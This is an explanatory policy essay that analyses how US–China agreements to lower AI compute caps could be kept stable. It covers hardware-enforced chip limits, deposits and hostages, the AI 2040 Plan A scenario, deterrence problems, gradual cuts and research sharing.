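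With enforced rules, a state couldn't start a large training run just because its leaders had changed their minds. It would have to break into its own chips or manufacture new ones without the device, and its rival might notice in time to respond. This challenges two premises of the defection argument: that nobody can make a state carry out a cut, and that a state about to leave can still use its chips.

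Even so, Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone would probably be more stable overall. Their model sets the value of the agreement at 1, the value of winning a race at 1.5 and the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 10%. The first state to leave gains if its chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. If both states' chips are unlocked, the rival can respond at once, and the first to leave wins only a little more than half the time. But if one state secretly finds a software flaw that unlocks all its chips, it can leave while its rival's chips are still locked, and its chance of winning could be well above 74%.

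The authors would favour enforced rules if a state could gain a decisive advantage in the few hours before its rival responded, though they don't find this very plausible at present.

### Who can change the limit

Chips with built-in rules need updates, if only to fix security flaws. In the basic design that Aarne and Petrie describe, a small group of major states must all sign each update. Updates expire after a set period, perhaps three months, and a chip without a current one stops working. To keep one state from extracting concessions by refusing to sign, a smaller number of states can extend the existing rules.

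This last provision is awkward if only the United States and China sign. If one signature is enough for an extension, either government can keep the old, higher limit in place indefinitely and so cancel the cut, which the device was meant to prevent. If an extension needs both signatures, either government can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

The two governments could avoid this by putting the whole timetable into the chips at the start. Each chip would lower its own limit on the agreed dates, and any change would need both governments' signatures, so neither could cancel a cut alone. This design is as rigid as an automatic timetable, though, because neither government could speed up the cuts alone if algorithms improved faster than expected.

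Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, which would allow the rules to be loosened but never tightened. Owners might accept this more readily because no later update could take anything away from them. However, the first limit would have to be very low to remain adequate as efficiency improved. If efficiency rose 10x a year, a limit meant to last three years would have to start a thousand times lower than one adequate only on the first day. There would be no later cuts to cancel, but states would have to make the whole sacrifice at once, and fewer governments would sign.

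### How ready the technology is

No one has yet built a chip that could enforce a treaty between rivals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these devices as conceptual and recommends developing simpler controls in parallel, including licences that a chip can check offline. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the technical feasibility of 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most, such as measuring compute on the chip and enforcing limits in hardware, are the least mature. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of these devices is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the kinds of rules they can enforce.

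Rivals would also have to trust the device. If one country designed it, the other would suspect a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest a public design, or two processors in each device, one from each side, which must both authorise the chip to run. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. That is a reasonable deterrent against tampering with a whole data centre's chips, but weak protection if a single compromised device is enough to leak a powerful model.

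Older chips are another gap. Governments could count them and perhaps fit some with the device, but others would stay unprotected, and a country that makes its own chips could start making more unprotected ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the parties must specify which types of chip they will track to enforce any compute threshold. The paper covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary graphics cards could also be used to violate the threshold, a question that matters more as the cap falls.

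### Destroying chips ahead of the deadline

States could get a similar effect with much simpler technology by destroying chips early. In the earlier example, two states each had 900,000 chips and had to destroy 600,000 of them by a deadline. If both destroy them two years early, neither gains an advantage by leaving the agreement just before the deadline. Each state can also watch the other's chips being shredded without learning what they were used for.

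Destroying chips is permanent, unlike limiting them through software. If algorithms improve more slowly than expected, two governments can agree to raise a software limit, but they would have to buy replacements for destroyed chips. Until then, hospitals and companies would go without chips they could have used. If one side cheated, the other would also have less hardware to respond with.

A state could still make new chips. If it made 50,000 a month, it would replace its 600,000 chips within a year, so the agreement would have to limit production too. That may be feasible for now because, as Aarne and Petrie note, no country has its own complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. Limiting production would become harder if China or the United States built one.

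Not replacing old chips would be gentler, but probably too slow. If a fifth of the stock wore out each year and efficiency rose threefold, the remaining chips could do 2.4 times as much as the whole stock did the year before. To hold output steady, a state would have to shrink its stock by two-thirds each year.

The fuses in the sealed devices might offer a compromise, by permanently disabling chips on an agreed date. But Petrie and colleagues deliberately separate the self-destruct mechanism from the rest of the device so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Connecting it to a timetable could give hackers or the rival government a way to destroy a country's AI chips all at once.

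## Ways to reduce what a defector would gain

A state that keeps its chips and remains free to leave may still make a promised cut if it would gain too little by leaving. In the three-year example, any arrangement that lowered R's payoff from leaving in year 3 by more than 5 would save the whole agreement.

### Deposits and hostages

Rulers once backed treaties by handing over relatives as hostages. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving a hostage makes a promise believable, because the giver will suffer for breaking it. He saw the nuclear balance as a huge exchange of hostages, since each side could destroy the other's cities.

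The simplest modern equivalent is a deposit of money. R could deposit 6 and get it back after making the cut. R should be willing to do this, since it gets 41 if the agreement holds and 18 if it collapses.

If D holds the deposit and can keep it when the agreement fails, D gets 17 plus the deposit by leaving in year 2, against 33 for staying. A deposit above 16 would therefore tempt D to end the agreement, or to accuse R of a breach and keep the money, so D can safely hold between 5 and 16. If better algorithms raised R's payoff from leaving above 41, any deposit held by D that was large enough to restrain R would also tempt D.

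In *Credible Commitments* (1983), an article about contracts between companies, Oliver Williamson argues that a good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it and worthless to the party that holds it. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage should choose the plainer one, because the other ruler will be less tempted to keep her. A neutral third party could also hold the deposit, but it would have to decide whether a breach had occurred, and a great power might not accept its ruling.

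Russia's central bank reserves in the West were in effect a very large deposit before 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of them after Russia invaded Ukraine. The risk of losing access to this money did not deter the invasion, perhaps because Moscow doubted that Western governments would freeze so much. The freeze may also make other governments less willing to leave assets abroad.

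Patell and Guest warn that a fixed penalty means less to a state that AI has made much richer. This applies to any sum agreed today. The most ambitious hostage proposal uses AI hardware, which would grow in value along with the AI economy.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation in the form of a story. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors think superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the story's release on 9 July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the US government does what they recommend. Other governments in the scenario are supposed to follow their own interests.

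The story runs as follows:

- **2028–2029:** A US president who fears losing control of AI offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts, partly because it is behind and would gain from a tie.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies train stronger models in monitored data centres. Both countries raise the permitted level of capability at the same time and by the same amount.
- **Mid-2030s:** They stop at AI that matches the best human experts, and use very large numbers of these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
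- **Around 2040:** Once they trust the AI systems, governments give them control over the most dangerous decisions, such as nuclear launches. Superintelligence follows.

Plan A is close to the opposite of a falling compute cap because hardware keeps growing. The two governments limit progress mainly by restricting new training methods. Neither has to scrap chips on a timetable, but each must keep to its commitment of not using its growing stock of chips to race the other.

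To keep track of that stock, according to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. Auditors from both countries would work in the factories. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records, and the owners would move them into data centres that the other side could inspect. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

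Companies would also have to publish activity logs from their research data centres online as the work happens. Kokotajlo argues that monthly audits would give a company a month to cheat between visits. If everyone can read the logs, rival companies and foreign governments will look for violations too. Customers' conversations would stay private.

The hostages are the data centres that each country builds after the deal. Plan A offers two ways to destroy them if the deal fails, and Kokotajlo would use both:

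- Chips in American data centres would need a regular code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States.
- The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Each could then seize the other's without attacking its homeland, and the staff would probably wreck the chips before the troops arrived.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the co-authors, explains why the sites should be so close to the rival. If they were further away, the two countries might fight over them, one might succeed in defending its own, or neither might bother to attack. Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", in proportions that reflected the balance before the deal, and both would fall back on these reserves if the new data centres were gone.

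The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of catastrophe even if they do. One supplement gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. What happens to the data centres if the deal fails is therefore one of the most important parts of the plan.

### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

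In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the stored hardware to dry wood piled near a fire. By the project's own figures, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project also estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI-driven research about five times as fast. A burst that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the deal fails and the data centres survive, the world could be in more danger than if nobody had signed it.

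He doubts that a rival could react in time. The rival would have to detect the breach within days, while the defector might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for gaps in the monitoring. The defector might also disable the switches, fly in troops to defend the sites, or copy its new models elsewhere before losing the chips. Having more countries involved would make this harder. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European breakout.

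Davidson worries most that a government would choose not to carry out its threat to destroy a defector's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed the American ones, but both countries would keep theirs if China joined the race instead. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation discourages an attack. Here the same fear discourages the punishment, so the threat is itself time-inconsistent.

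An invented example shows how the threat could weaken. Suppose an illegal American project might cause a disaster that would do China 100 units of harm. Early in the deal, destroying the American data centres would lead to the loss of China's own new ones, a harm of 20, so China should do it if it puts the chance of disaster above 20%. If China's economy later depends on AI so heavily that the loss would do 60 units of harm, it should hold back unless the chance is above 60%. As the data centres become more valuable each year, the defector has more to lose, but so does the country that carries out the threat. Davidson adds that this country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the defector could rebuild quickly. By then, these could make up most of the physical economy.

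Kokotajlo replies that the losses are supposed to be large. If they were small, governments would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. He accepts that a rival might decide not to act, for example if a new president said that American companies had found a safe route to superintelligence and other countries thought this was probably true. But he argues that if they weren't frightened enough to act, the risk would be lower than it is now, and several years of slower AI development would have gone into safety research.

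This is a fair answer if the only alternative is an unrestricted race, but it doesn't make the deterrent reliable. In the example, China would let a project with a 50% chance of disaster go ahead once its own loss had reached 60. To fix this, Davidson suggests having AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation, which would carry the same risk of a false alarm as Patell and Guest's automatic switch.

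### Reasons to strike first

A government might also use its power over the rival's data centres even if nobody had cheated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers at length how to destroy compute but includes almost nothing on how to settle disputes before that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that worries American regulators, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both ban it. Few governments would want to give a rival such power over their economies without agreed procedures for settling disputes.

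In the comments, the critic adds that China might cripple everyone's compute because China depended on it less. Suppose the two economies are the same size, and the new data centres account for half of American output and a fifth of Chinese output. If both countries lose them, China's economy will be 60% larger than America's. A government that cared mainly about relative power could count that as a victory.

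Cold storage could tempt the side with larger reserves to provoke mutual destruction. According to Davidson, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, while the reserves would be split 80% to 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore increase the American lead from less than two to one to ten to one. Davidson uses these figures to argue that China would be reluctant to punish an American breach, but they also imply that the United States could gain by provoking mutual destruction. China would keep the algorithms it had learned in the meantime, which would offset part of the American gain.

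The most dangerous case is a state that secretly frees its own chips from the switch. It could then cut off the rival's codes while keeping its own data centres running. Without the deal, it would have to bomb the rival's data centres to shut them down, which is a much harder decision.

The critic also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Each government would therefore worry that the other might destroy its data centres for an unrelated reason. A co-author of the plan replied that they had debated how much procedure to include and would welcome a better scheme, but that even this loose arrangement is better than none. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he worries most about regulators approving something dangerous by mistake.

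### Leaving less to race with

Governments could avoid accumulating compute instead of relying on a threat to destroy it. Davidson leans towards freezing the construction of data centres and chip factories, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal failed, a defector would have to build for a long time before it could use its full strength. The two governments could also add hardware later if they needed it, whereas few governments would agree to tear down existing data centres.

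Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He still prefers growing hardware, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because extra chips let developers choose safer methods that need ten times as much compute. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests working out a version that mainly limits compute, and notes that it would be easier to enforce.

In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter goes further by proposing to destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that print the finest circuits. The commenter thinks rebuilding would take 10–20 years, giving diplomats time to revive a failed deal. A Plan A author replies that this might be as good as their own proposal or better. However, a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more.

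These arguments add to the case for lowering a compute cap by removing hardware. If a limit on training runs lets states keep buying chips, they accumulate hardware that a defector could use (the dry wood in Davidson's metaphor), without even a switch to destroy it.

### Cutting in small steps

Governments can also reduce what a defector gains by giving it less to exploit at any one time. Schelling argued that two parties who would never trust each other with a large promise may trust each other with a series of small ones. If each has to contribute $1 million to a joint project, whoever pays first can lose all of it. If they instead take turns paying $10,000, neither risks more than a single payment, and each payment is evidence that the next will follow.

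Anat Admati and Motty Perry tested this idea in *Joint Projects Without Commitment* (1991). In their model, two players take turns contributing to a project that is worth nothing until it is complete, and they can't get their contributions back. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a stock of chips that stays dangerous until the two states have destroyed almost all of it.

Suppose completion is worth 10 to each state, and that waiting one turn reduces any future gain by a tenth. Working backwards from the end:

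1. A state will pay up to 1 to finish the project now, because waiting for the other to finish it would leave it with 9.
2. One turn earlier, a state will pay up to 1.71 to bring the project within reach of that final payment.
3. The turn before that supports up to 1.39, and earlier turns support less and less.

These payments never add up to more than 10, however many turns the states take. The project is worth 20 to the two states together, but if it costs 12, neither will make the first payment. Paying in small steps lets the states share the cost of a cheap project, but some projects that would benefit both never start.

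A compute cap may bring some benefit from the first cut, as cooperation does in Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas's *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002). In that model, two players choose how far to cooperate, and can raise that level but never lower it. If one fails to take its next step, the other can punish it only by refusing to go further. This threat weakens as the players approach the end, because less cooperation is left to withhold.

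Suppose a state's yearly payoff is 10*y* − 5*x*², where *x* is its own cut and *y* is its rival's, each as a share of the cut that would be best for both. If both make the full cut, each gets 5 a year. If one makes the full cut and the second does nothing, the second gets 10 a year forever, because its rival can't undo the cut. So neither will make the full cut in one step.

At each step, carrying on must be worth at least as much as staying put while the rival takes its next step and then stops. With a discount factor of δ, the fastest path that meets this condition is

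*x*(next) = δ/2 + *x*(now)²/(2δ)

| Years since the start | Share of the full cut, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 77% |
| Limit | 90% |

A state that took the first step alone would lose about 1 a year, compared with 5 if it made the full cut alone. This is safer, but cooperation slows down and never goes beyond 90%. The limit in this example equals δ, so governments that value next year at only half of this one would stop halfway. Faster steps help because each side gets its reward sooner. If the two states moved every month and were just as patient over a year, the limit would rise to about 99%.

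### When algorithms outrun the steps

The faster algorithms improve, the harder small steps are to arrange, because the cap must fall faster just to hold capability constant. If no single cut may exceed a fifth of the current cap, the two states would need about five cuts a year at an efficiency gain of 3x a year, or one every eleven weeks. At 10x they would need about ten a year, and at 16x about one a month.

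Each side also has to confirm that the other has made its cut before making its own next one. If inspectors need three months for this, there can be only four cuts a year, and lowering the cap tenfold in a year would require cuts of 44% each, which are no longer small steps. Quicker inspection would allow smaller cuts, but governments resist it because it would cost more and reveal more.

Small steps also don't limit what a state can gain by means other than skipping cuts. A secret method that made training four times as efficient would help it as much as skipping six cuts of a fifth each. And if each cut shifts power slightly in the same direction, the shifts add up, so a patient state that is losing power may still prefer to leave the agreement before it has lost too much.

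Fast algorithmic progress helps because a cap that has to offset it always needs another cut, so a defector always has future cooperation to lose. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, by contrast, the players run out of future steps. Fast progress also helps a state recover sooner if its rival cheats, since at 3x a year better algorithms make up for a one-fifth cut in compute within eleven weeks. But cuts that only offset progress hold capability constant, so these benefits would not help two governments that wanted to reduce it.

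### Sharing what the AI can do

If both states have access to the same AI, neither has to fear that the other is pulling ahead. In the earlier example of Powell's condition, the deal failed because the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.2. If the rising state shared enough of its advances to keep that chance at 0.4, the deal would hold.

Publishing research is the simplest way to share. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the basic purpose of Plan A is to let both countries take their time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Companies that had to publish their methods would find it hard to keep a lead and would have less reason to seek one. But in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter reports that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic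 progress would have to come from regulation.

Published methods also reach secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a hidden project could use 38% of all AI progress if companies published their research in full. The figure would be 24% if a select group of cleared auditors reviewed the research and released only the parts relevant to safety. Under strict secrecy it would be 7%, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether the AI was safe. The same co-author estimates a risk of about 20% that a secret project overtakes the official ones or is on course to do so.

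Davidson also argues that under Plan A, companies could publish dangerous methods that nobody was allowed to use. A state that left the deal could then adopt all the banned methods at once. Its rival could do the same, so the gap between them might not change much, but both would have more to gain by moving first.

Sharing also takes away the leader's lead. Davidson fears that China would draw level with the United States in algorithms and come much closer in compute, and would be in a stronger position to win if the deal then collapsed. That would give the United States, as the declining state, a reason to leave early. Gan found that near-equal rivals also have less time to respond to a breakout. So sharing may remove the fear of falling behind in the long run but make the years of catching up more dangerous.

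Governments could give each other access to their models instead of sharing the methods. The country that built a model would run it and sell access to the other on equal terms. Unlike a published method, access can end the day after a breach. In the three-year example, members-only access worth 6 to R in the final year would be enough to keep R in the agreement. However, the supplier could also cut off access for other reasons, and few armed forces would rely on a service their main rival could switch off.

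Finally, the two countries could do all their advanced AI work at a single site. *5 Plan A scenarios* notes that this would make monitoring easy but governance hard. Researchers would be tempted to smuggle new methods home, and whoever controlled the land the site was on would have a great advantage if the partnership broke down. Losing control of the AI there would also affect everyone's AI at once.

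| Feature | What it changes | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A defector loses money or another asset | A holder whom both sides trust to judge a breach | The holder keeps it unfairly, or AI makes the defector too rich to care |
| Switches held by the rival | A defector's new chips stop working | Fast detection and switches that nobody can bypass | The rival won't sacrifice its own chips, or one side disables its switch and strikes first |
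| Data centres in third countries | The rival can seize them without attacking the homeland | Willing hosts and no military presence nearby | The owner defends them, or copies its models elsewhere first |
| Cold storage | Both sides fall back on their older stocks | Agreement on each side's share | The side with the larger share gains from a collapse |
| Less hardware | A defector needs years to build up | Limits on chip factories as well as chips | Hidden chips and secret algorithms matter more |
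| Small steps | Each breach gains little | Quick confirmation of every cut | Cooperation stalls, or algorithms improve faster than the steps |
| Published research | Neither side can easily keep a lead in methods | Open logs and enforceable bans on dangerous methods | Secret projects benefit, and the leader may leave early |
| Shared use of models | A defector loses access to the other side's AI | A supplier that keeps access open | The supplier cuts it off in an unrelated dispute |
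| One joint site | Neither side has a separate project to advance | Agreed rules and a location both accept | One side seizes the site or smuggles out its methods |
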